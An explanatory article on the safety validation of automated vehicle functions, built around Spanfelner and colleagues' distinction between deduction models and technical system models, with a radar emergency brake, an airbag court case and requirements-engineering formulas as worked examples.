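# Deduction models and technical system models in safety validation

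## What are the deduction model and the technical system model?

The deduction model and the technical system model are two descriptions of an automated system that engineers use to judge whether it is safe. The *deduction model* is the whole set of assumptions that the system or its designers use to infer the state of the world and what will happen next. The *technical system model* maps real situations to what the system does in them, such as braking or not braking. Spanfelner, Richter and four colleagues drew the distinction in 2012, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, for electronic functions that support a driver or intervene in an emergency. They worked at Bosch, which supplies such systems to car makers, and at TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company.

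Antilock brakes and electronic stability control need little information beyond the state of the car itself. Spanfelner and colleagues consider the physics behind them complete enough to show that the design contains no unsafe behaviour. A system that reacts to other traffic must also identify the objects around it and predict what the people steering them will do. To do this in time, it has to make assumptions that will sometimes be false. Spanfelner and colleagues think better sensors and computers will never remove this weakness, because no prediction of other road users will be complete enough to rule out every mistake. The difference from older systems is still one of degree, since they find simplified models in almost every function, including the airbag.

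### Terms from safety engineering

A *safety goal* is a top-level statement of what must not happen. Engineers identify the hazardous events a system could cause and write a goal for each, usually without referring to a particular technology. One of Spanfelner and colleagues' examples is a ban on unintended activation of the emergency brake. Engineers cannot test directly whether an activation is "unintended", so they derive a *specification*, an explicit description of the required behaviour. It might require the brake to stay off if the sensor detects no obstacle.

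Even this seemingly simple step relies on an assumption, because the rule secures the goal only if the sensor detected nothing in every case of unintended braking. The goal itself also rests on a judgement. People ultimately want nobody to get hurt, and some needless braking endangers nobody, so banning all of it means judging that a blanket ban is a reasonable way to prevent injuries.

*Verification* checks that a system conforms to its specification. *Validation* checks that the system, or an assumption behind it, is adequate for the safety goal in the real world. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a Bosch paper that shares one author with the 2012 paper, distinguishes the two by purpose. In its terms, the intended purpose is what someone explicitly stated, and the aimed purpose is what that person actually meant. Verification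 compares descriptions that engineers can, at least in principle, write out in full. In validation, one side of the comparison is what people meant, which no one can write out in full.

A brake produces a *false positive* if it makes an emergency stop when any collision could still be avoided, and a *false negative* if it fails to brake when a collision is unavoidable.

Either error can have two very different origins. One is a component fault, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its design. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when such faults make electrical and electronic systems malfunction. The first edition (2011), in force when Spanfelner and colleagues wrote, expressly excluded "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does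 its job when nothing is broken.

The other origin is a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness that causes unsafe behaviour even though no hardware or software component is faulty. ISO (2022) covers these weaknesses in a separate standard, ISO 21448, and divides them into gaps in the specification and limits of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor. In one of its examples, an emergency brake misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and stops the car, although every part of the brake works. ISO acknowledges that these weaknesses could be classed as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals only with departures from it.

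### The radar emergency brake

Spanfelner and colleagues explain their two models using a system that triggers an emergency brake if and only if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable. They consider the hazard that a needless stop causes the traffic behind to run into the car. The safety goal is therefore to avoid emergency braking unless a collision is unavoidable. They note that other goals are possible but use only this one for simplicity.

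The designers have to choose a sensor before they can turn the goal into a technical specification. The example uses radar alone. This choice affects everything that follows, because the designers' assumptions will be about what a radar can tell apart, and a camera would require different ones. Poddey and colleagues similarly point out that metal structures in the surroundings may matter to a radar-based system, whereas heat radiation may be irrelevant as long as no sensor responds to it.

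From there the signal passes through four steps. Spanfelner and colleagues treat the first two together and name only some of the assumptions listed here. The others follow from what each step must do.

1. *Estimation.* The system turns radar reflections into locations and velocities. It assumes that a group of reflections belongs to one physical object, roughly where the signal puts it and moving roughly as fast.
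2. *Interpretation.* The system treats certain patterns of reflections as vehicles. It assumes that vehicles produce these patterns and that other things do not. For this to be strictly true there would have to be a one-to-one correspondence between real scenes with vehicles and radar reflections, and the variety of scenes is infinite, so the designers work from a sample.
3. *Prediction.* The system computes a measure of how critical the situation is by asking whether any path remains on which the vehicles could still avoid each other. Here the assumptions concern reaction times, the condition of the tyres, the behaviour of other drivers and perhaps the course of the lanes.
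4. *Triggering.* If the measure indicates that no such path is left, the system brakes. It assumes that this result amounts to what people mean by "unavoidable", and that braking is then the better thing to do.

The example fails most visibly at the interpretation step. The radar does not register the height of objects, so it may mistake a coke can or a gully cover for a car. A different sensor might fix that case, but Spanfelner and colleagues argue that the problem would recur in another form. Their example is the dummy cars that developers use in tests, which the sensor detects as vehicles even though hitting one does no damage.

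Even a simple assumption about how cars reflect radar takes work to establish. *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung* (Weitzel, Winner and colleagues, 2014), a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes how another group measured cars of several classes from different directions to find a representative radar signature. The group did this to determine how a test target must reflect radar to stand in for a car.

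If the prediction step used only physics, without the shaky assumptions, the system could detect an unavoidable collision only several hundred milliseconds ahead. Braking hard, at 9 metres per second squared, for 300 milliseconds reduces a car's speed by roughly 10 km/h. To provide a reasonable benefit, the system has to decide earlier, which requires assumptions about what the drivers will do.

The deduction model is the set of all assumptions made in the four steps. The technical system model is the single mapping that results, from the real world to the triggering of the brake. In the example of the can on the road, the deduction model contains the false assumption that whatever reflects in this way is a car, and the technical system model contains the fact that the car brakes for a can.

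Parts of the deduction model are in the car's software, for instance as a number for tyre grip, and parts are in requirements documents, so it is not a single module that could be removed from the car. Other parts may exist only in the designers' heads. Poddey and colleagues count a mental model that a developer applies unconsciously as a model, just as they do written requirements and code. They also use "deduction" more loosely than a logician would, to include generalising from observations, such as deriving a radar signature from a sample of cars.

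After naming false positives and false negatives, Spanfelner and colleagues write in the 2012 paper that "the latter" might violate the safety goal. This should be "the former", because a needless stop violates the goal as they state it and a missed stop does not. The can and the gully cover are both examples of needless stops.

### The general definitions

Earlier in the paper, Spanfelner and colleagues define both kinds of model for engineering in general. A *system model* is a collection of functions f: I → O, where I is the set of system inputs and O the set of outputs. It can be as informal as a paragraph of text or as formal as a mathematical language with exact rules. A project has several system models, arranged in levels. The safety goals are at the top, and below them is the specification, which describes behaviour only at the system's boundary with its environment. Lower models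 add the architecture, the division into hardware and software, and the choice of algorithms.

A *deductive model* (the paper uses "deductive" and "deduction" interchangeably) links two neighbouring levels of that stack. Formally, it is a mapping F from the upper system model to the lower one. F translates the upper model's inputs and outputs into those of the lower model, and assigns each upper function a lower one. In the braking case, the upper level might contain an "obstacle" and the lower level an object with a certain trajectory. The deductive model is the knowledge or guess that lets an engineer replace the first with the second.

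This gives verification an exact meaning. Suppose f is a function in the upper model and f′ its counterpart in the lower one. The lower model is a faithful refinement if

F(f(x)) = f′(F(x)) for every input x.

Under this equation, an engineer gets the same result whether they work out the reaction at the upper level and then translate it, or translate the situation first and then work out the reaction at the lower level. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property a homomorphism. The translation F appears on both sides of the equation, so the check doesn't test whether F is adequate. The equation can hold even if F lumps together things that must be kept apart for safety. Spanfelner and colleagues distinguish several ways a deductive model can fall short, including oversimplifying and relying on samples alone.

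These definitions do not quite match the braking example. The general account has many deductive models, one for each step down the stack, while the example has a single model consisting of all the assumptions. Spanfelner and colleagues are most interested in the model that leads from the safety goals to the specification. They add that the literature sometimes calls this model the environment model.

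The other mismatch, which has larger consequences, is in where the models start. A system model in the general sense starts from the system's inputs, which for the brake are radar signals, while the technical system model in the example starts from the real world. Let s be the sensing process that turns a real situation w into a signal s(w), and let f be the function that turns signals into actions. The brake as a whole then maps w to f(s(w)). If a can and a car produce the same signal, f must give the same output for both. Someone who examines f alone sees a signal of the "car" type and a braking command, as specified. Only someone who starts from the real situation and knows that the object is a can will see the mistake.

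From here on, "technical system model" therefore means the mapping that starts from the real world, and "deduction model" means the whole set of assumptions. In the braking example, Spanfelner and colleagues use "system model" both for the technical specification and for the mapping from the world to the brake. Here, "technical system model" means the mapping that the finished system actually carries out, including any errors its builders made.

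### A notation for the two models

Restating the braking example with a few symbols makes the two models easier to distinguish. These symbols do not appear in Spanfelner and colleagues' paper.

- w is a real-world situation, with everything physical in it that affects the outcome, down to the wear of the tyres and the noise in the radar.
- h(w) is the action that the safety goal requires in w.
- g(w) is the action that the system takes in w. The function g is the technical system model, and in terms of the previous section g(w) = f(s(w)).
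- A is the set of situations in which all assumptions of the deduction model hold.

The goal "no emergency braking unless a collision is unavoidable" only forbids braking when a collision is avoidable, so it does not define h for every situation. A brake that never fired would satisfy the goal but be useless. Defining h fully also requires the system's purpose, which is to brake if and only if a collision is unavoidable. Then h(w) is "brake" when a collision is unavoidable in w and "do not brake" otherwise.

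Four situations show how the symbols work together.

| Situation w | Is w in A? | h(w) | g(w) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead stops dead and no way round it remains | Yes | Brake | Brake | Correct |
| A coke can lies in an otherwise empty lane | No: something other than a car reflects like one | Do not brake | Brake | False positive |
| A collision is unavoidable because the tyres are worn, but the system counts on a swerve that needs good ones | No: the tyres grip less than assumed | Brake | Do not brake | False negative |
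| The system takes a gully cover for a car just as a collision with a real car beyond it becomes unavoidable | No: something other than a car reflects like one | Brake | Brake | Correct by luck |

If the designers reasoned correctly from their assumptions and the engineers built the system accordingly, then g(w) = h(w) for every w in A, so the system acts wrongly only outside A. It can also act correctly outside A, as the brake does in the last row.

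Being in A also differs from being within the *operational design domain*, which ISO defines as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function. A manufacturer might declare a brake fit for dry motorways in daylight. If a can is lying on such a motorway in daylight, the situation is inside the declared domain but outside A.

None of this shows how to write down the sets and functions. Engineers can observe g one situation at a time by running the system, as in a *black-box test*, which judges a system by its inputs and outputs alone. They can say what h requires in a situation described to them, but they cannot list all situations. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could classify every possible combination of system, purpose and surroundings as valid or not. They write that validation would then reduce to verification, because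 there would be a complete description to check against. No such observer exists, so engineers have to gather evidence about g, about A, or about both. Spanfelner and colleagues think that evidence about either may be enough.

### Three meanings of "environment model"

Spanfelner and colleagues also call the deduction model the "environment model", which can be confusing because engineers use that term for two other things.

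In the 2012 paper, an environment model is the set of assumptions behind a design. It concerns cars, cans and drivers in general, and the designers settle most of it before any particular journey begins.

In much of the literature on robots and automated driving, "environment model" means a machine's representation of its surroundings, which it uses while it moves. Weitzel and colleagues call this a situation representation and regard it as the distinguishing feature of assistance systems that perceive their surroundings, since these systems derive their interventions from it. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025), on making autonomous agents comply with rules, gives occupancy grid maps as one form. Such a map divides an area into cells and records how likely each is to be occupied. In *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026),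 a planner uses an environment model that describes the road and traffic around one vehicle in a structured form, including available lanes, speed limits, signal timing and the predicted positions of other vehicles.

The third meaning is the artificial world of a simulator, with its streets, weather and traffic. ISO distinguishes this world from the vehicle's own picture of its surroundings in a note on the word "scene". Only a simulation can model a complete and objective scene, because its programmers place every object. On a real road, the vehicle's picture is incomplete, uncertain and possibly wrong. The distinction is less clear in practice. The hybrid-vehicle paper uses the same formulation to feed its planner and to set up light, medium and heavy traffic by changing the number and spacing of the surrounding vehicles, which is close to what a simulator does.

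The coke can example shows how the deduction model, the car's picture of the road and the simulation differ. The assumption that radar reflections like the can's come from cars is part of the deduction model, and it was false before the car left the factory. The entry "stationary car, 30 metres ahead" is part of the picture that the car computes at one moment on one road. An engineer can correct that entry, for instance by adding a second sensor reading, without changing the assumption that produced it. A simulated street contains the can only if a programmer put it there, and the simulated car will wrongly brake for it only if the programmer also gave it a realistic radar reflection.

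## Why can a system that meets its specification still be unsafe?

When the radar brake stops for a Coke can, it does what its specification requires. An engineer could compare every line of the software with the specification and find nothing to correct, because the specification itself is based on a wrong assumption about the world.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave this dependence a logical form in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). They separate the *machine*, the computer-based system that a project will build, from the *environment*. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course handout drawn from their paper, defines the environment as the portion of the real world relevant to the project. Their account uses three kinds of statement.

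- The *requirement* R is a condition that people want the environment to satisfy. For the brake, R is that the car makes an emergency stop only if a collision is unavoidable.
- The *domain assumptions* W describe what the environment is like, however well or badly anyone builds the machine. For the brake, W includes three claims: only vehicles produce vehicle-type reflections; if a vehicle really is there and the calculation finds no way round it, a collision is unavoidable; and the car makes an emergency stop only if the machine commands one.
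- The *specification* S describes what the machine does at its boundary with the environment. Here, the machine commands an emergency stop only if it receives vehicle-type reflections and the calculation finds no way round.

The case for the machine then has the form

W ∧ S ⇒ R,

or in words: if the assumptions are true and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds. For the brake the proof takes four steps. If the car makes an emergency stop, the machine commanded it (by W). So there were vehicle-type reflections and no way round (by S). So a vehicle was there (by W), and a collision was unavoidable (by W). Three of the four steps depend on W.

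Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. Their course follows *A reference model for requirements and specifications* (2000), in which Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the framework. That paper also covers implementation, through a second implication that the program, running on its hardware and operating platform, must satisfy S. Verification establishes whether it does. Engineers can also check on paper that R follows from W and S, but neither check shows whether W is true.

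The division of labour makes the problem worse. According to *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a specification gives the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Large projects depend on this, because programmers would take too long if they had to study road litter before writing code. But it also means that the people who write and check the code have no reason to know about cans on the road.

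Zave and Jackson distinguish W from R and S by grammatical mood. W is indicative, which means it states what is true, while R and S are optative, which means they state what people want to be true. Engineers can make S true by building the machine properly, but W has to be true already.

If W is false, the proof of W ∧ S ⇒ R is still correct but gives no information about R, because an implication with a false left side holds whether or not the right side is true. In the notation of the previous section, A is the set of situations in which W is true (the capital W is unrelated to the small w, which stands for a situation). The coke can and the lucky stop for a gully cover both lie outside A, but R fails only for the can.

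If R does not follow from W and S, the engineers can improve the design, weaken the requirement, or add another assumption to W. Adding an assumption is tempting because it always makes the proof easier and requires no change to the design or the requirement. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other and every requirement follows.

*Four dark corners* and the reference model show where W belongs in the argument but give much less guidance on how to find out whether W is true. A later paper, *The engineering roles of requirements and specification*, complains that the reference model separates the phenomena of the world from those of the machine but does not explain how this separation can help assure that a system is valid.

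### The four-variable model

David Parnas and Jan Madey's *four-variable model*, a scheme for documenting control software, covers a similar subject but splits the connection between the world and the program into parts.

| Variable | Meaning | In the radar brake |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored, m | What the system should respond to | Kinds, positions and speeds of the objects ahead |
| Input, i | What the software receives | Digitised radar reflections |
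| Output, o | What the software sends | The command to the brake |
| Controlled, c | What the system should influence | The deceleration of the car |

Five relations connect the variables. IN describes how the sensors turn m into i, SOF how the software turns i into o, and OUT how the actuators turn o into c. NAT contains the limits that nature sets, for instance on how hard a car can brake. REQ states which values of c people require for which values of m. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the variables,

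NAT(m, c) ∧ IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

REQ corresponds roughly to R and SOF to S, while NAT, IN and OUT together correspond to W. The match is loose because Zave and Jackson let each project decide whether the sensors belong to the machine or to the environment. Having three relations instead of a single W lets an engineer see which one an assumption belongs to. The can, for example, falls under IN.

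If IN relates a car and a can to the same input, no program can be acceptable, because REQ demands braking for one and forbids it for the other. Engineers who described IN accurately would discover this before writing any code, and would know they needed another sensor or a weaker requirement. If they left the can out of IN, the proof would succeed even though IN was false. The finer division therefore helps people ask about the right physical facts, but a false IN undermines the conclusion just as a false W does.

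### What verification compares

Spanfelner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from abstraction. Every model omits details, so it groups different real things into one class, and the system treats all members of that class alike. Engineers need this grouping to design a brake, because no two lorries are identical. The grouping is sound if the members of a class share every property that matters to the safety goal.

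Verification, whether by review, testing or formal proof, relies on the translation F from the previous section without checking it. In one example from the 2012 paper, two real objects produce the same pattern of edges in a video image. One of them could never be an obstacle, but the system treats it as an obstacle, and every verification step succeeds.

Verification would expose the error if the upper model listed cans as a separate kind of object, with the instruction not to brake for them. F would translate cans and cars into the same radar pattern, so the lower model would brake for both, contradicting the upper model's instruction for cans. But verification covers only the inputs that the upper model contains, and a designer who had thought to list cans would already have known about the problem.

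Spanfelner and colleagues therefore find that ISO 26262 assumes, without stating it, that experience or proof has already shown the deductive models between the levels to be appropriate. This assumption is often reasonable for mature technology. They contrast radar braking with the airbag, a far older function.

### The airbag case

An airbag controller measures acceleration and cannot sense an accident directly. In the designers' model, a certain acceleration in a certain direction stands for an accident. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a German court case in which, by their account, a pothole caused the same acceleration and triggered the airbag, which led to an accident. They stress that the engineers knew the model in advance and used it in a complete specification, and that no implementation error caused the accident.

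Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) decided the case, VI ZR 107/08, on 16 June 2009. Its judgment, *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), supports only part of this account. The driver of a BMW 330d sued the manufacturer after both side airbags on his side of the car fired in April 2003. He claimed that they had gone off as he drove through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that they had injured his carotid artery, causing a stroke.

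The appeal court in Jena, advised by an expert, found that heavy blows to the underbody had caused vibrations very similar to the impulse of a crash. It ruled out a manufacturing defect because the airbag system had behaved as designed. It also ruled out a design defect, reasoning that the state of the art offered no way to prevent the misfire, so the driver lost the case.

The BGH set this judgment aside. It accepted the finding on manufacturing, which the driver had not challenged, but found legal errors in how the appeal court had assessed the design. Under German law, a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible and that are reasonable given the danger. Usual industry practice may not meet this standard. The expert had described a system in which ultrasonic sensors around the car would detect contact with an object and the controller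 would check their readings before firing. The appeal court had not established whether such a system was ready for production at the time or what it would have cost.

The manufacturer also could not rely on the defence that the danger was unknowable when the car went on sale. In May 1999 it had recalled the predecessor model to change the control software because side airbags could misfire. It then believed that a further revised system had fixed the problem. The BGH held that mistakenly believing a known danger has been fixed does not make that danger unforeseeable. It sent the case back to Jena for further findings without deciding whether the manufacturer was liable.

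So the court did not establish that a pothole triggered the airbag. The driver's own account gives the pothole as one of two possibilities. "The same acceleration" is also stronger than the appeal court's finding of very similar vibrations. If two signals are identical, software that reads only those signals cannot tell them apart, but a finer analysis might distinguish signals that are merely similar. The engineers interpreted the case in terms of deduction models and classes of events, which the judges did not discuss.

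The interpretation still fits the central finding that the system behaved as designed and fired without a crash. Under German law, a product has a design defect if the design itself falls below the required standard of safety. Showing that a car matches its design therefore rebuts a claim of a manufacturing defect, but not a claim of a design defect.

### Oversimplified models and thresholds

A deductive model is *oversimplified* if it leaves out a factor that people need in order to tell relevant cases apart. For example, a model that uses only acceleration leaves out whether anything has hit the car from the side. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe a medical example in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an essay on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. Developers of a model that allocated care to high-risk patients used past healthcare costs as a proxy for the severity of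 illness. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their proxy would hide it.

With airbags, most readings are unambiguous. Small accelerations mean no accident and very large ones mean an accident. Between them lies a narrow range, which Spanfelner and colleagues call an epsilon neighbourhood, in which both crashes and harmless knocks occur. The controller must do something at every reading, so the designers choose a threshold θ within this range and open the airbag if the acceleration a exceeds it. Two error rates follow:

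false positive rate = P(a > θ | no accident)

false negative rate = P(a ≤ θ | accident)

Raising θ can only lower the false positive rate and raise the false negative rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test campaign records 1,000 crashes and 1,000 harmless knocks, with 20 of the crashes and 30 of the knocks in the ambiguous range.

| Position of the threshold | Needless openings | Missed crashes |
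|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 30 | 0 |
| Middle of the range | 12 | 9 |
| Top of the range | 0 | 20 |

No position removes both kinds of error. The usual safety goals that an airbag must open in an accident and must not open otherwise therefore conflict within the range, and the designers have to decide which mistake is worse. Engineers plot this choice as a *receiver operating characteristic*, a curve that shows how many real cases a detector catches at each rate of false alarms. Spanfelner and colleagues expect optimisation to shift the curve slightly but not remove the trade-off.

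The designers of the radar brake face a similar choice. They could make it respond only to moving objects, but it would then ignore a broken-down car as well as cans and gully covers.

Spanfelner and colleagues think the ambiguity usually doesn't matter in practice because the range is so small. Whether it matters depends on how often cars enter that range. In the invented campaign, crashes and knocks are equally common, but on real roads a car hits potholes far more often than it hits other cars. If each of a million cars took 1,000 hard knocks a year and only one knock in ten million opened an airbag, airbags would still open needlessly 100 times a year.

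### Probabilistic models

If the available sensors allow only an oversimplified model, designers can add further indicators. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result a *probabilistic model* and treat it as a special case of oversimplification. The added indicators are not conclusive by themselves, but they raise confidence where the main signal is ambiguous. The ultrasonic sensors in the airbag case would have worked this way. If the underbody takes a blow but the sensors detect nothing touching the side of the car, it is probably not a crash, though a sensor covered in mud might also detect nothing.

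Adding an indicator, unlike moving a threshold, brings in new information. It can reduce both kinds of error at once by separating events that look the same in the first signal. The drawback is that W then contains a probability that crashes produce the combination of signals, instead of a fact such as "only crashes produce this signal", and someone has to justify that probability.

The logical argument survives this change in a weaker form. Since R follows from W and S together, R can fail only when W or S fails, so

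P(R fails) ≤ P(W fails) + P(S fails).

Verification can bring the last term close to zero, but the bound on the risk is still at least the probability that the assumptions fail. Spanfelner and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 handles probabilities only for hardware failures, for which engineers have enough data to judge the rates. They knew of no commonly accepted data on the probability that a fault-free component misreads a situation.

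### The deductive gap

Poddey and colleagues extended the 2012 analysis from particular models to the whole development process. When engineers turn one description of a system into another, the new description corresponds to the old one only under certain assumptions. If an assumption is false, even temporarily, as when ice on the road invalidates an assumption about tyre grip, the result may differ from what the earlier description required. Poddey and colleagues call this difference the *deductive gap*.

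A gap between what people want and what a system does can open when someone first puts the wish into words, when a team divides a requirement among components, or when a programmer turns a formula into code. Poddey and colleagues use *semantic gap* for problems that arise when people make statements in ordinary language more concrete, and *specification gap* for the difference between a specification's effect and what people implicitly wanted. The conference paper *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (2019) describes gaps between required, specified and implemented behaviour, and attributes them to violated assumptions.

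The gap is systematic, unlike a random hardware failure such as a burned-out chip, which disables the brake in one car. Every car in the series is built on the same false assumption about reflections, so each will brake for the same can at the same angle and distance.

Later work cannot close the gap either, because each step in an orderly process starts from the previous description. If the designers leave cans out when they define vehicle-type reflections, the architects, programmers and testers who rely on that definition will leave them out too. Adding detail at those levels makes the description more exact but doesn't correct the omission. Poddey and colleagues conclude that the team has to return at least to the level at which it lost the relevant cases and redesign from there, which makes early omissions especially expensive to fix.

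Kroll and colleagues argue that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because safety depends on how components, operators and organisations interact. In the terms used above, each component has its own S and its own W, and part of each W concerns how the other components behave. The designers of a braking controller may assume that the radar reports a new object within a certain time, while the radar's designers assume that brief delays do no harm. Both teams can meet their specifications even though these assumptions conflict. Kroll and colleagues add that engineers judge conformity under conditions they have assumed, such as simulated fog for a self-driving car's cameras, so their verdict depends on whether they foresaw the conditions of use.

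### Tests that share the design's assumptions

Testing can help by exposing the system to something outside the documents, but not if the same assumptions determine what the testers try. Poddey and colleagues call the result a *misleading argument*, in which the tests appear to support a false belief. They consider this much worse than missing evidence, presumably because a team can at least know when evidence is missing.

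Testing could miss the radar brake's error in two ways. The testers might choose their situations from the deduction model, which contains only vehicles and empty lanes. They would then test with dummy cars and empty lanes, and the brake would pass every trial. Or they might record real traffic, including cans, but use the radar's own classification to decide which objects were vehicles. They would then count each stop for a can as a correct stop for a car and miss the counterexample in their own data.

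Probability theory shows why such a pass is worthless as evidence about the assumption. Evidence changes the odds on a hypothesis by the ratio

P(pass | the assumption is true) / P(pass | the assumption is false).

If the test never includes a can, the brake is equally likely to pass whether or not it is true that only cars reflect like cars. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass leaves the odds of that claim unchanged and doesn't support it. The test may still show that the software runs and that the brake responds to cars.

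Poddey and colleagues make the limits of such tests precise by comparing three sets. The *expected* is what the models of the system, its purpose and its surroundings describe. The *effective* is what is actually the case once the system operates. The *valid* contains everything that leads to no unacceptable loss. Around the expected they draw a ring for deviations that an assumption monitor, a check during operation that an assumption still holds, would register. The overlaps produce eleven areas. Five of them contain only possibilities that the real system never reaches, such as good designs nobody used. The other six look like this:

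| Area | Does reality match the expectation? | Valid? | Can tests based on the designers' model find the problem? | What else can reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | There is no problem | – |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| 3 | No | Yes, by chance | No | A monitor |
| 4 | No | No | No | A monitor, possibly after a minor incident |
| 5 | No | No | No | An unacceptable loss, or observation in the real world |
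| 6 | No | Yes, by chance | No, and they may seem to confirm the error | Observation in the real world |

Tests based on the model are therefore good at finding the problems in area 2, where the model describes the behaviour correctly but the designers wrongly judge it acceptable. For example, the designers may expect the brake to fire for any metal object in the lane and consider this acceptable. Their tests will produce such stops, and people who watch them can object.

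The stop for the coke can belongs in a different area, because the designers expect the car to stop only for vehicles. Poddey and colleagues sort whole combinations of system, purpose and surroundings, but their scheme is easier to follow when applied to single situations. With no monitor in place, a stop for a can with a lorry close behind falls into area 5, and the same stop on an empty road falls into area 6. Braking triggered by the gully cover at the right moment also falls into area 6, although the car would pass a test that checked only whether it braked when it should.

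The "no" in the table holds only if the model supplies both the situations and the standard for judging them. A test driver measuring something else may come across a can and see that the car has stopped for no good reason. Poddey and colleagues count this as real-world observation, the only source of evidence they think can reach areas 5 and 6. They also warn that it is hard to observe a sample of the world that represents everything relevant to the system.

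A team cannot look up which area its system is in, because that would require direct knowledge of the effective and the valid, and the team has only its models of them. The boundary of the valid also moves, because it depends on the losses that society will tolerate. The public might regard needless stops on empty roads as a nuisance for years and then come to see them as unacceptable. The system would then pass from area 6 to area 5 without any change to the car. Since the team's models contain no such stops, they would not show that the system had become unsafe.

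## How can the assumptions be validated on their own?

Engineers can validate an assumption on its own by comparing it with the real world instead of testing the finished system. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that sorts objects in a video into "cars" and "others" by their size and trajectory. Running the algorithm on recordings and counting its mistakes would test the system model. To validate the deduction model, engineers would check whether every object with the size and trajectory of a car really is a car.

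An assumption usually doesn't hold in every situation, so engineers also need to know how often it fails and what happens then. They write down each assumption, look for the conditions that would break it, estimate how often these occur and how often a failure leads to harm, and compare the total rate of harm with a rate that people accept. Spanfelner and colleagues outline most of this procedure as an extension of ISO 26262. The standard uses numerical targets only for hardware failures, and the procedure applies the same treatment to false assumptions.

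### Finding what breaks an assumption

An assumption has to be specific enough for someone to find it false. "The radar detects vehicles" is too vague, but "only vehicles produce vehicle-type reflections" is disproved as soon as someone finds a metal can that produces one. The engineers can then replace it with a testable claim about frequency, such as "at most one can in 50 produces a vehicle-type reflection". Splitting broad assumptions also helps. For example, whether a car can still swerve depends on its tyres, the road surface and the driver, and the evidence for each comes from a different source.

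*Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a dissertation written in cooperation with Volkswagen, sorts the conditions that cause trouble for automated vehicles into three types: the presence or absence of something in the surroundings, a particular behaviour, and an interaction between several things. For the radar brake, examples would be a can in the lane, a driver who swerves at the last moment, and a guard rail that reflects the radar signal from a passing lorry.

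Zhu looks for such conditions in two ways. In the first, experts model a driving scenario, work out which manoeuvres would be hazardous in it, and ask what in the environment could cause them. Starting from the manoeuvre helps because an expert can ask what could cause a needless emergency stop without having to think of cans first, but the experts can still only name causes they can imagine.

The second way starts from test drives in city traffic. Zhu reconstructs the situations in which the automated driving system disengaged, using the lists of objects the car detected at the time. Those lists contain perception errors, so the reconstruction has to correct inaccurate objects, remove false ones and add missed ones.

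Neither method can show that the list of conditions is complete. Weitzel and colleagues point out that any calculation built from such factors requires a sufficiently complete set of them, and in 2014 they knew of no procedure for judging whether a set was complete enough.

### The drink-can calculation

Spanfelner and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that a can lies at the right angle, at a critical distance and with a critical relative speed. They give no figures, so all the numbers below are invented.

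| Factor | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| A can lies in the car's lane | Once per 1,000 km |
| It lies at an angle at which it reflects like a car | 1 in 50 |
| The radar still takes it for a car at the critical distance | 1 in 20 |
| The car is travelling at a critical speed | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying these gives

1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000,

or one needless stop in ten million kilometres. A million cars that each cover 10,000 kilometres a year would make 1,000 needless stops a year.

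The distance factor depends on whether the misreading lasts until the car reaches the critical distance, because a car driving towards a can passes through every distance on the way. The factor is easy to get wrong if one considers a randomly chosen moment instead. A can within radar range is probably not at the critical distance at that moment, which suggests a very small probability.

A needless stop harms someone only if something else also happens, such as the car behind running into the braking car. Suppose another car follows too closely to stop in time during 1% of all driving. The 1,000 stops would then cause 10 collisions a year.

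#### Where the numbers come from

Engineers can estimate each factor separately. They could count cans on a sample of roads and use a test track to measure the effect of the angle. If they place 149 cans at random and none reflects like a car, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 50 does, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. A test car would have to drive about 149,000 kilometres to meet that many cans by chance. The main practical advantage of testing the assumption directly is that engineers can create the rare condition as often as they like. The placement has to be realistic, though, because they would learn little about crushed cans from new, upright ones.

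The chance of a collision depends partly on how well people react, which engineers can study with volunteers. Weitzel and colleagues examined how many participants are needed to show that drivers can control a situation. A code of practice for driver assistance systems sets a minimum of 20 valid trials, but by their analysis at least 29 people must take part, and all of them must control the situation. If only 90% of drivers could do so, the chance that all 29 would succeed would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%.

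Such a test is unlikely to declare a dangerous situation controllable, but it also rejects many situations that most drivers could handle. Even when 95% of drivers can handle a situation, the test fails more than three times out of four. Strictly, a pass applies only to the situation the volunteers experienced. Weitzel and colleagues note that engineers may have to repeat the trials if the system or the situation changes.

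#### Comparing the total with an accepted rate

Whether ten collisions a year is acceptable depends on the accepted rate. Spanfelner and colleagues would at first let whoever is responsible for the system set that rate, but they would prefer suppliers and carmakers to agree eventually on a common figure, as the industry has for hardware failures. Without a common figure, two manufacturers could reach opposite verdicts from the same data.

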